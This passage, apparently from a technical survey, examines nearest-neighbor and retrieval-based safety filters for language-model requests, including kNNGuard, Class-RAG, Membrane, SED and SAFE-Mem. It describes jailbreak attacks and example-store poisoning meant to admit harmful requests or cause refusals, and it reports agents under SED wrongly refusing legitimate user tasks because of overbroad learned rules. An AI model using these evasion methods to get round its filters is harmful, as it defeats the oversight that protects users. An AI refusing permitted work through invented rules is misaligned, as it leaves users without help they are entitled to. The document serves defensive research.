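The standard test of this idea used pictures and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) took a network trained to recognize the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet. They stored its representations of the training pictures and measured each new picture's distance to its 1,000th nearest neighbor. They set the distance limit so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, which requires no examples of unfamiliar ones. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar pictures that also passed. The first column uses only the network's confidence in its own answer. In the last column, the network had contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of pictures with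 the same label.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Network's confidence | Neighbor distance | Neighbor distance, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (living things) | 55.0 | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| SUN (scenes) | 70.8 | 68.9 | 49.0 |
| Places (scenes) | 74.0 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| Textures | 68.0 | 10.9 | 15.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 54.7 | 38.5 |

With ordinary training, neighbor distance's lead came entirely from textures, which look nothing like photographs of objects. Contrastive training helped much more on the other three collections, so the representation mattered at least as much as the rule. When Sun and colleagues skipped scaling each representation to length 1, nearly all the unfamiliar pictures passed, because familiar pictures had longer representations and so were far from one another.

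A later benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), separated unfamiliar pictures that resemble the known classes from those that don't. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, neighbor distance had an AUROC of 0.902 on the dissimilar pictures, compared with 0.852 for the network's confidence. On the similar pictures, neighbor distance did worse than confidence, with 0.711 compared with 0.760. A jailbreak disguised as an ordinary question is closer to the similar pictures.

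There is a theoretical argument for using distance. If the *k*th nearest of *n* stored examples lies at distance *r*, the density of familiar inputs around the request is roughly:

density ≈ *k* ÷ (*n* × volume of a ball of radius *r*)

A large *r* therefore means that familiar inputs are rare in that region. Sun and colleagues proved that a suitable threshold on *r* gives the same decisions as the optimal rule calculated from this density estimate. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the crowded regions. Attackers have reason to violate this assumption by writing inputs that fall in the crowded regions, where harmless requests are.

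Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach. A network trained to tell known classes apart learns features for that purpose, so a familiar input can lie far from known examples in those features, and an unfamiliar one can lie close to them. They find that larger models and more data do not remove these errors.

Reported results for text are more favorable. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), plain cosine distance works very well for spotting unfamiliar text because language models spread their embeddings fairly evenly in all directions. *Trust The Typical* (2026) treats jailbreaks as unfamiliar by definition, since they must deviate from natural language. That is plausible for a nonsense suffix but much less so for PAIR and persuasion attacks, which produce fluent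 requests.

### Distances that bunch together

Distances between random points vary much less, relative to their average, in a thousand dimensions than in two. Suppose each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In two dimensions, two random points are on average 1.8 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are many times closer than others. In 1,024 dimensions, the average is 45.2 and the standard deviation is 1.0, so nearly every pair is between 42 and 48 apart.

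Real embeddings can come close to this model. In *Trust The Typical*, the distances of 10,000 safe texts from their common average in a 1,024-dimensional space closely follow the theoretical distribution. Texts on the same subject still cluster, which is why nearest-neighbor filters work at all. But a request with no related example in the store is about equally far from everything in it. Its nearest neighbors are then close to arbitrary, and weighting by inverse distance hardly helps, since an example at distance 42 gets only 14% more weight than one at distance 48. Raising a distance limit by a few percent can also turn "no match" into a match with most of the store.

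### Hubs

High-dimensional stores also tend to contain hubs, examples that turn up among the nearest neighbors of a great many unrelated requests. The reason is visible in the formula for squared distance. With coordinates measured from the center of the data, the squared distance between a request *q* and a stored example *x* is:

|*q*|² + |*x*|² − 2*q*·*x*

The first term is the same for every stored example, and the last averages out to zero over many requests. That leaves |*x*|², so an example near the center is closer than the others to the average request. In the 1,024-dimensional model, |*x*|² averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. When |*x*|² is three standard deviations below average, it lowers an example's squared distance by about 136, while the last term typically changes that distance by only about 60.

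A mislabeled hub can cause wrong verdicts on many different subjects. Other examples are almost never among a request's nearest neighbors, so adding an attack of this kind to the store gives little protection. An operator can easily find both kinds by counting how often each example appears among the neighbors of logged requests. In a store of 100 prompts with *k* = 13, the average prompt appears in 13% of the neighbor lists, so one that appears in 60% is worth checking.

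Subtracting the average and then scaling every list to length 1 removes this cause of hubs, because |*x*|² is then the same for all examples. kNNGuard does both, but it uses the average of its stored prompts. If new requests all differ from the stored prompts in the same direction, subtracting that average doesn't remove the shared difference. The stored prompts that point in that direction then become neighbors of all the new requests.

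### kNNGuard on long inputs

Length produces such a shared difference. Ronchetti built kNNGuard stores from prompts of at most 256 tokens, then tested them on short inputs (at most 256 tokens), medium inputs (257 to 1,000) and long inputs (up to 6,459). The two tasks were detecting harmful content in Aegis 2.0 and detecting answers that a passage does not support in the HaluBench benchmark. Each length band contained 248 to 300 inputs. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it.

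| Task and score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, activations only | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Harmful content, activations and embeddings | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| Unsupported answers, activations only | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Unsupported answers, activations and embeddings | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.557 |

On long inputs, the activation vote did little better than chance on either task, but it still produced scores. Ronchetti attributes the decline to three causes.

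Inputs stop resembling the stored examples mainly because a language model's final activations drift as it processes more text. kNNGuard standardizes each coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of its short stored prompts. If these are 40 and 10 for one coordinate, and length pushes a harmless long prompt to 68 and a harmful one to 72, the standardized values are 2.8 and 3.2. When many coordinates shift like this, the shared shift outweighs the difference between harmless and harmful, and the vectors for all long prompts point in nearly the same direction. Ronchetti compared the average of the stored supported answers with the average of new ones. On Qwen, the cosine similarity was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones.

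The sentence encoder cuts off every text after 256 tokens. In HaluBench, the question and answer come after the passage, so the encoder never reached the answer in any long input. The cut-off was not the deciding factor in the embedding vote's poor result, since the vote was close to guessing on short inputs as well. On harmful content, the cut-off did no damage and may have helped, because signs of harm ran through the whole prompt and the encoder compared one short text with another. The embedding vote alone had an AUROC of 0.785 on long harmful content, better than the combined score.

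The filter compresses thousands of tokens into one list of numbers per layer, so a single harmful sentence changes each list only slightly.

HaluBench combines six datasets on subjects from finance to medicine, and the store of short examples came entirely from one of them. The longer inputs may therefore have differed from the stored examples in subject and style as well as length.

### Repairs that worked and repairs that did not

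Ronchetti tried four repairs, none of which involved training:

- A mixed store replaces half of the short examples with long ones.
- Two separate stores, each with its own averages and layer weights, serve inputs of up to 256 tokens and longer inputs.
- A newer sentence encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, processes up to 32,768 tokens without cutting anything off.
- Window pooling scores a long prompt at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation vote gets these intermediate values from the same single pass. The embedding vote scores overlapping chunks of text instead.

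The next table gives the AUROC on long inputs. The last two rows add to the two-store version one step at a time.

| Version | Harmful: activations | Harmful: embeddings | Harmful: combined | Unsupported: activations | Unsupported: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short store | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Mixed store | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.570 | 0.554 |
| Two stores | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.607 | 0.515 |
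| + new encoder | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.607 | 0.522 |
| + window pooling | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.562 | 0.484 |

For harmful content the repairs worked well. Window pooling gave the best activation score, 0.828, but the best combined score, 0.886, came from using two stores with the old encoder, and the embedding vote alone did slightly better than that. The mixed store lowered the combined score on short prompts, by 0.02 on Qwen and 0.05 on Gemma, because it averages two groups of activations that lie far apart. Using two stores avoids this, but an operator would have to check the threshold for each, because an AUROC within one length band doesn't show whether a score of 0.6 means the same thing in both.

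None of the repairs fixed the detection of unsupported answers in long inputs. The best result was 0.607, and its confidence interval overlaps that of the original 0.556. Window pooling lowered the score again because the answer comes at the very end of the input, so activations from earlier positions contain no information about it.

On medium inputs, the mixed store raised the activation score for unsupported answers from 0.710 to 0.853, but two stores lowered it to 0.649. The long store held only examples of more than 512 tokens, and many medium inputs fell into the gap between the stores. Ronchetti nevertheless recommends two stores as the default. An operator who follows that advice should first check how many requests fall into such a gap.

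The embedding vote also lowered the combined score for unsupported answers. With two stores, combining the votes reduced the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.515 on long inputs and from 0.649 to 0.610 on medium ones. kNNGuard favors the more confident vote, even if it is uninformative. Ronchetti advises turning off the embedding vote for this task. On long harmful content, the activation vote was the weaker one, and it also lowered the combined score. Confidence doesn't show which vote is reliable for a task, so the combination rule needs other evidence.

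### Could the distances have raised the alarm?

The long inputs were farther from the stored prompts. On HaluBench, the mean cosine distance to the 13 nearest stored prompts rose from 0.706 to 0.869 for Qwen and from 0.676 to 0.842 for Gemma. An operator who charted this average every day would notice if traffic shifted toward long inputs.

An alarm for single requests is harder, and these averages do not show whether it would work. That depends on how widely the distances vary within each group. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a limit that passes 95% of short inputs would flag about 95% of long ones. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a limit set the same way would flag only 29%.

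Distance is also an imperfect guide to error. On both models, the average of the medium-length inputs was farther from the stored average than the average of the long inputs, but the filter was more accurate on the medium-length inputs. Counting tokens detects changes in length exactly and takes less computation than a distance alarm. The alarm would be useful for changes nobody thought to measure, such as a new subject, language or style of attack, but an operator would have to test it separately on those.

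### Examples from the wrong source

A judge that relies on retrieved examples also performs poorly when its store has nothing relevant, as Class-RAG did on the I2P++ image prompts before Chen and colleagues added examples from the new sources. This raised its area under the precision-recall curve from 0.229 to 0.791 on plain prompts, and from 0.235 to 0.677 on average over plain and disguised versions. (The paper's text gives 0.677 and its table gives 0.912, but the table's own entries average 0.68.) The new examples helped least on prompts disguised with inserted punctuation marks, where the area was still only 0.318.

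When the researchers showed the judge no examples, it averaged 0.303 on the same prompts, so four examples from the original store had made it worse than none. A "no match" rule would help here too, because the system could leave out examples that are too far from the input instead of always supplying the nearest four.

Adding a modest number of relevant examples raised the average substantially, to 0.501 with 212 additions, 0.554 with 425, 0.577 with 850 and 0.677 with all 1,691. On a second outside dataset, whose prompts resemble the training data, the area rose from 0.917 before any additions to 0.985 afterward.

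### New kinds of attack

Membrane's main tests used the same six attacks that its store was built from. To test it on an unfamiliar attack, Choi and colleagues left out each attack in turn, built a small store from the other five, and then sent the system a stream of requests, half from the missing attack and half harmless. One version kept its store frozen. The other could revise its store after each verdict, guided by a reviewer model that was not given the correct labels. Every request was new to the system when it arrived. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for the frozen store, then the percentage for the learning store near the end of the stream.

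| Missing attack | HarmBench attacks admitted | HarmBench harmless refused | AgentHarm attacks admitted | AgentHarm harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.2 → 16.4 | 5.0 → 5.1 | 42.0 → 23.2 | 4.0 → 10.7 |
| PAP | 46.6 → 27.0 | 2.5 → 5.4 | 73.9 → 34.5 | 5.1 → 17.0 |
| TAP | 15.9 → 8.0 | 2.8 → 4.5 | 27.8 → 14.3 | 9.1 → 15.1 |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4 → 3.2 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 31.2 → 1.8 | 7.4 → 13.0 |
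| FlipAttack | 15.0 → 0.7 | 5.0 → 4.8 | 33.0 → 6.5 | 8.0 → 17.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8 → 20.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 53.4 → 39.9 | 4.5 → 9.4 |

Learning roughly halved the attacks admitted on both benchmarks. It raised the false refusal rate by about one percentage point on average on HarmBench, and from 6.4% to 13.8% on AgentHarm. The test conditions were also easier than those of a real service, because half the stream consisted of attacks, all of one kind, and each came with a matching harmless request for the system to learn from. In real traffic, a new attack might make up one request in many thousands, and someone would have to notice it and write the harmless counterpart.

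Choi and colleagues also built stores from a single attack and tested them on the others. They scored each store by the harmonic mean of the share of attacks blocked and the share of harmless requests admitted. On HarmBench, the score averaged 92.8 when the store and the test used the same attack and 80.8 when they differed. On AgentHarm, the averages were 79.0 and 69.5. The researchers describe this as keeping 87% to 88% of the same-attack performance.

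That description overstates the store's contribution, because the judge can already stop many attacks without one. In a separate experiment with a slightly different version, the judge alone scored 60.5 on HarmBench and 71.5 on AgentHarm. Those averages are probably a little higher because they include undisguised requests. Even so, a store built from a different attack seems to provide roughly two-thirds of the improvement on HarmBench and almost none on AgentHarm.

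Fine-tuning on the same examples blocked more of the missing attack but also more harmless requests. When Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the five other attacks, it let through only 0.9% of the missing attack on HarmBench, compared with 12.7% for the learning store. But it refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6% to 5.4%. The model had become stricter in general without learning to recognize the new attack. On OR-Bench-Hard, it refused 94.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 33.5% for Membrane.

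### Retraining a guardrail in production

Retraining can avoid that problem if it uses more and better-chosen data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural judge with 1.7 billion parameters that the Chinese security company Sangfor put into production on March 30, 2026 and updated repeatedly from April to June. Two of the researchers work for Sangfor.

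Each round begins when the company's security team confirms that a new threat is getting past the judge and collects at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless but similar in style or subject. The system keeps every text that the current judge classifies wrongly or with low confidence, along with a sample of the rest. It then trains a fresh judge on everything collected so far. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the team used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat.

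The table covers six of these threats, in the order the company dealt with them. The figures are F1 scores on test sets drawn mostly from Sangfor's own traffic.

| Threat | March version | Just before its own round | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
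| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The middle columns show that a neural judge, too, learns little about one threat from training on others. Five rounds of training on other threats raised its score on mathematical symbols by only 11 points, and a round on that threat then added 28. Later rounds did not undo the gains from earlier ones, and scores on six general benchmarks stayed about the same or improved.

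The judge made different kinds of mistakes on different unfamiliar inputs. The March version missed 57% of the harmful gambling requests and blocked 67% of the harmless role-play requests. An operator therefore cannot compensate for unfamiliar traffic by making the threshold stricter or looser everywhere.

Sangfor also uses neighbor distance as an alarm. The system selects conversations whose mean cosine distance to their ten nearest training texts is above the 99th percentile of distances among the training texts. It then groups them and alerts the security team only when a group has at least 30 members. This avoids the weakness of an alarm on single requests, because a person reviews a pattern instead of every odd message. Still, Ming and colleagues acknowledge that new categories of harm are discovered mainly through customer reports.

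AdaptiveGuard, a rival system in their tests, relies on such an alarm and retrains only when its detector flags inputs as unusual. The detector never flagged the false territorial claims or the physical-harm misinformation, which read like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to them. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the texts.

Sangfor's system handled 14 of the 15 threats that came up between April and June. The security team took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after two failed rounds. The models that write the training texts are weak in that language. Ming and colleagues deliberately kept human confirmation at the start of each round, because a system that learns from live traffic without it would be easier to poison.

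## Tampering with the example store in practice

Anyone who can edit a nearest-neighbor filter's example store can break the filter in seconds, as quickly as an operator can repair it the same way. This sabotage, known as store poisoning, can involve adding, relabeling or deleting examples. The possible damage depends mainly on the attacker's access.

### Who can change the store

A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen staff account may be able to make any change to the example store. A contractor who labels examples can mislabel them but may be unable to delete them. The supplier of a collection that the operator imports can add entries but can't change entries from other sources. If the filter learns from traffic, every user has some influence because their requests may become entries, although the system decides how to label and word them.

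Some operators use human review to guard against that last route. For example, the judge that Ming and colleagues describe learns from a new threat only after Sangfor's security team has confirmed it.

Some attackers want harmful requests to get through. Others want the filter to refuse harmless requests, which could make a service useless for a particular subject or push its operator to switch the filter off.

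The request from the worked example shows that a single change to the store can alter a risk score. Its five nearest examples originally gave a score of 0.60 in a plain vote and 0.69 with votes weighted by 1/*d*. The table gives the scores after such a change, assuming that the sixth-nearest example is safe and lies at distance 0.32.

| Change | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.69 |
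| Add a safe example at 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Relabel the closest unsafe example as safe | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Delete the closest unsafe example | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Add an unsafe example at 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.50, any of the first three changes would let the request through, but this verdict was already close. If all the neighbors were unsafe, an attacker would need to add three safe examples to win a plain vote among five. In the weighted vote, one would be enough if it were very close to the request, because an example at distance 0.01 has a weight of 100. Weighting makes it easier for a new example to take effect, whether an operator or an attacker adds it. An operator can prove how many changes a verdict would survive, as the next section explains.

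### Membrane's poisoning test

Choi and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoning on Membrane, whose judge reads stored "cells" that describe attacks and harmless requests that resemble them. They built a clean store from 80 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then added poison at a rate of 10% or 20%. The poison presented harmless requests as unsafe in one test, to cause refusals, and harmful requests as safe in the other, to let attacks in.

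The experiments simulated two attackers. One controlled the feedback that Membrane learns from but could not see inside the system. A language model still wrote the cells, and ordinary code still checked them for format and near-duplicates. The other knew the exact cell format and wrote poisoned cells directly into the store.

| Attacker and poison rate | False refusals (harmless shown as unsafe) | Attacks admitted (harmful shown as safe) | False refusals (harmful shown as safe) |
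|---|---|---|---|
| Clean store | 10.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Learning loop, 10% | 10.8 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Learning loop, 20% | 15.4 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Direct writing, 10% | 22.1 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Direct writing, 20% | 32.1 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Direct writing at one-tenth weight, 10% | 10.0 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Direct writing at one-tenth weight, 20% | 10.8 | 2.1 | 5.8 |

Poisoning the example store raised the false refusal rate, to nearly three times the clean rate in the worst case, but barely changed the attack success rate, which rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 240 decisions, and if the test was that size, the rise represents one more successful attack. Even poison meant to let attacks through tended to cause more refusals instead.

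Poisoned cells rarely reached the judge. Membrane retrieved them at most 9.2% of the time, and its retrieval critic, which discards irrelevant cells, removed 33% to 44% of those it retrieved. Choi and colleagues attribute the steady attack success rate to the judge treating cells as background that it can overrule. But the judge often didn't overrule the cells that caused false refusals. A more likely explanation is the imbalance that appeared when Class-RAG's developers reversed its labels, where the judge accepted reasons to block much more readily than reasons to allow.

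The result may also look better than it should because the harmful requests were easy to catch. With a clean store, Membrane admitted only 2.1% of them, compared with 9.1% on average in its main HarmBench tests.

The test also covered only added cells, but an attacker with direct access could delete cells too. In Choi and colleagues' step-by-step comparison, the judge let through 52.8% of attacks when it had no store. Deleting useful cells would therefore probably help an attacker much more than adding false ones.

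Choi and colleagues describe another attacker, whom they did not test, with access to both the store and the judge's prompt. This attacker could write the "allow" side of a cell to exploit that prompt. Choi and colleagues conclude that stopping this requires access control and monitoring in addition to the filter.

### What the one-tenth weight does

The last two rows of the table show a defense based on provenance, the record of where an entry came from. Membrane ranks cells by similarity multiplied by a weight, normally 1. When the researchers gave unvetted cells a weight of 0.1, Membrane never retrieved the poisoned ones, and its behavior returned to roughly the clean level.

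This comes close to banning unvetted cells. Membrane's similarity runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for two representations at right angles. An unvetted cell that matches a request perfectly scores 0.1, so it ranks below a vetted cell unrelated to the request. A useful new cell would rank just as low until someone vetted it.

The weight also gives no protection against the attacker in the learning loop, because Membrane gives full weight to the cells it writes itself, whatever feedback led to them. And the defense is useless if an attacker who can write to the store can also change the weights.

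### A rule that was too broad

A store can also go wrong even when every step of the learning process works as designed. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) examines Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a system that protects agents. When SED's judge classifies an agent's action as harmful, a language model writes a general rule against it, which SED stores and retrieves for later tasks.

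In the main experiment, SED was given one genuine attack that had fooled the agent, correctly classified it as harmful and learned from it. It should have learned to refuse a certain routine action only when the instruction came from an untrusted source. Instead, it often learned to treat the action itself as dangerous, and the agent then refused it even when its own user asked.

Across ten runs, the agent completed all 50 legitimate tasks of that kind with a clean store but only 18 of 50 with the new rule. It wrongly refused at least one task in every run with the new rule. Performance on unrelated tasks did not drop. The original attack failed in all 60 attempts, so the attack success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

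The damage varied between batches, with 36% of the tasks completed in the first and 52% in a second. Further attacks of the same kind did not broaden the rule. After a period of harmless use, completion recovered to about 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule.

The poisoning works only if the agent falls for the attack, because otherwise SED has no harmful behavior to learn from. Noor and Jiang saw the effect with two protected models, Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b. Three others (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3) resisted the attacks, so the poisoning could not start.

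This failure can also happen without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes misjudged harmless behavior that looked sensitive, such as summarizing a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it, and SED then wrote restrictive rules from those cases too. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

They also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, including false evidence meant to fool the judge and extra entries meant to crowd out a useful rule. All five failed, though some of the tests were small. The judge rejected false evidence in all ten cases, but a method that works a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

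### Two repairs

Noor and Jiang tried two ways to keep new rules narrow. One borrows Membrane's idea of pairing by giving the model that writes the rule a similar harmless example along with the attack, so the model has to identify how they differ.

The other repair tests each proposed rule before SED stores it. A language model writes eight legitimate requests for the same type of action, and the system checks whether the rule would refuse them. Separate code checks whether the rule forbids an action without considering who asked for it. If the rule is too broad, the model gets two attempts to write a narrower one that still catches the original attack.

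| Version | Tasks completed, Nemotron | Tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| Paired harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Rule tested on legitimate requests | 88% | 60% |

Both repairs helped on both models and blocked the original attack, but neither restored the 100% the agents achieved with a clean store, and neither repair was clearly better than the other. A practical advantage of testing rules is that nobody has to choose a harmless example by hand. In the ten Nemotron runs, 15 proposed rules were already narrow enough, the system narrowed nine others, and one stayed too broad after both attempts.

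Some wrongful refusals remained even when the rule correctly exempted requests from the agent's own user, because the agent applied the rule too cautiously. An operator therefore has to test how the agent applies a rule as well as check its wording. With a nearest-neighbor filter, by contrast, the operator can recompute the votes on logged requests and see exactly how a new example will affect those requests.

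### Would a vote also fail toward refusal?

Membrane and SED both failed mainly by refusing too much. SED learns only from behavior it classifies as harmful, so each new rule is a reason to refuse. Safety training and the visible signs of harm in harmful requests, which probably caused Class-RAG's imbalance, may also have contributed.

A nearest-neighbor vote doesn't have this bias, because it ignores the wording of the request and weights "safe" and "unsafe" labels equally. Membrane's steady attack success rate is therefore no evidence that a nearest-neighbor filter would resist the same poisoning. If the filter stores examples with both labels, an attacker can shift its decisions toward either label equally easily.

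A filter that stores only attacks errs toward refusal when someone adds entries, because a new entry can only bring more requests within range. To let harmful requests through, an attacker would normally have to delete entries. LADE has a less obvious weakness because its threshold depends on how far apart the stored examples are. Adding a large batch of near-copies would lower the threshold the next time the operator recalculated it, and LADE would miss some attacks it used to catch. The operator can prevent this by removing near-copies before recalculating.

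A false example affects only the requests that have it among their nearest neighbors, so its damage is at least more local than that of SED's rule, which covered a whole type of action. The exception is a mislabeled hub, which can affect requests on many subjects.

### Storing an entry without trusting it

Provenance can do more than lower an entry's rank. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the long-term memory of AI agents, which picks up claims from web pages, emails and other outside sources. The main concern is that a claim can gain authority its source never had. For example, if a web page says a product has been approved, an agent may later treat the approval as its user's own decision.

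SAFE-Mem stores such claims but limits their use. It records each claim's strength, on a scale from description to permission, and the maximum strength allowed for its source. The lower of the two applies. A web page can supply only descriptions, so the agent can report the page's contents but can't act on them as a preference or permission.

With GPT-5.6-terra as the agent's model, SAFE-Mem stored the planted claim in 38.0% of attacks, but the claim came up when it could do harm in only 1.1%. Attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, versus 26.7% without a defense. Another system, which withholds everything that came from outside sources, did about as well, at 2.7%. But it lost most of what users had asked the agent to remember and answered only 9.6% of those requests correctly, compared with 86.3% for SAFE-Mem.

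Li and colleagues also tested a defense that looks for consensus among retrieved memories. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks against it succeeded 36.0% of the time with three reworded copies of the planted claim and 68.1% with five, because the copies became the consensus. Attacks on SAFE-Mem succeeded between 5.6% and 7.5% of the time, regardless of the number of copies. But SAFE-Mem doesn't check whether a claim is true, and it offers no protection if an attacker persuades the user to endorse a planted claim.

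An example store could use the same separation as SAFE-Mem, although SAFE-Mem is not a safety filter. A match with an entry learned from traffic could send the request to a person or a neural judge for review, while only a match with a vetted entry could block or allow it outright. Examples of new attacks would then trigger reviews as soon as they were added, and a planted entry would waste a reviewer's time instead of deciding the verdict.

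### What defenses cost when nobody is attacking

Most traffic is harmless, so nearly all the entries that a poisoning defense examines are legitimate. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four such defenses on an agent's memory of ordinary conversations, with no attack present. The most intrusive defense had a language model judge each memory whenever the agent retrieved it and drop any that seemed untrustworthy.

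It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. Reviewers found 48 of 50 sampled drops unjustified, and 26 of the 50 had removed something relevant to the question. The agent's accuracy did not measurably change, because most answers did not depend on the missing memory.

Bhowmik points out that this defense checked each memory without the question or the conversation it came from. It also repeated its mistakes, dropping each rejected memory 2.4 times on average. A similar check on an example store could do more harm, because the store's safe examples include harmless questions about poisons and weapons. These look suspicious out of context, and without them the filter would refuse more harmless requests. Vetting each entry once, when it enters the store, leaves time to consider more context and avoids repeated errors.

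### Cleaning the store by neighbor agreement

The oldest way to clean a store is the statistician Dennis Wilson's 1972 editing rule, which *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) describes. A program classifies each stored example by a vote among its *k* nearest neighbors, excluding the example itself. It marks every example whose label differs from the result, then deletes all the marked examples at once.

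Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied this idea to the training pictures of image classifiers. Against one attack, the method removed 799 of 800 poisoned pictures but also 0.6% of the clean ones. Against another, it removed all 510 poisoned pictures and 4.3% of the clean ones.

The defense works when genuine examples outnumber poisoned ones in the neighborhood. If *k* is more than twice the number of poisoned examples, they can't form a majority. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a *k* between one and two times the number of examples in the largest class. The defense also weakened when the class under attack had less than about 70% as many examples as the others. Copying that class's examples until the classes were equal in size solved this.

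*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) found that poisoned examples usually escaped removal when they outnumbered the genuine examples of the class under attack. In one test, stopping the attack completely required discarding more than 70 examples, 45 of them clean.

In a safety filter, the clean examples most at risk of deletion are those near the border between safe and unsafe. The store of questions about household chemicals from the section on oversight shows this, just after the operator added the attack at 0.48. With *k* = 3, Wilson's rule deletes that attack and the safe example at 0.40, although both are correctly labeled and they best show where the border lies. The four remaining examples still block the attack and allow the harmless requests at 0.38 and 0.42, but the result for the request at 0.45 now depends on how the program breaks a tie.

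The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) warns that repeating the procedure removes more of these informative border examples. When one class is much smaller, users of the method typically delete only from the larger one to avoid wiping out the smaller. For a safety filter, sending the marked examples to a reviewer is more sensible than deleting them automatically.

*GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defense for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It groups the documents by meaning and discards groups that look coordinated. This can catch the mutually supporting copies that defeat a neighbor vote, but it is weak when only a few poisoned documents are retrieved. It can also discard honest documents that happen to agree, which would be a particular risk for a store with many genuine rewordings of one attack.

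### Can people find poison by reading the store?

Reading the entries works best for catching obvious errors, such as a bomb-making request labeled safe or a rule that forbids an ordinary action regardless of who asks for it. Membrane holds at most 200 cells, so one person spending a minute on each could read them all in under three and a half hours.

Some poisoned examples are correctly labeled, however. In the attacks that Peri and colleagues studied, each poisoned picture still matched its label, but the attacker had altered it slightly so that the network's representation of it was close to those of pictures from another class. In a text filter, a genuine attack worded like an everyday medical question might have a similar effect. Its "unsafe" label would be correct and a reviewer would approve it, but it could cause the filter to refuse harmless medical questions with similar representations.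 To find such an entry, a reviewer has to check the requests it affects as well as its text.

### Honest mistakes

An accidental labeling error can do as much damage as a planted one. Meta automatically removes posts that match its banks of forbidden images. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how human reviewers wrongly added a cartoon criticizing police violence in Colombia to one of these banks, even though two reviewers had to agree before an image entered that bank.

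Facebook then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals. The successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers. The system had traced the error to a single entry in the bank, but the cartoon was still there a month later, when the Oversight Board took up the case.

Meta describes its remedies in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023. Some teams use an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals until someone reviews it. Reviewers can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank so the system doesn't remove it again. Meta declined to publish error rates for its individual banks, arguing that the rates would be misleading without context.

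A circuit breaker works whether the entry was a mistake or sabotage, but only for wrongful refusals, because people who get harmful requests through don't complain. An operator has to search for entries that let attacks in, for example by running known attacks through the filter after every change to the store.

Intent matters more for how the operator responds to a bad entry. Honest errors tend to be scattered, and correcting the label is usually enough. An attacker chooses entries for their effect and may have planted others, so finding a planted entry is a reason to suspend everything from the same source and close the route it came in by. The operator can do this only if they recorded where each entry came from.

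## What can be proved about tampering with the store

Choi and colleagues measured what two attackers could do to Membrane's store, but a cleverer attacker might have done more. Xiang, Wu and colleagues warn in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) that stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned claims of robustness based on tests alone. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that a decision cannot change while tampering stays within a stated limit, whatever the attacker knows or tries. For a nearest-neighbor vote, the proof is short, and an operator can calculate the limit for each request from the vote count.

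### The voting certificate

In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved how many changes can be made to the store without changing the result of a vote. They count adding, deleting, altering or replacing one example as one change.

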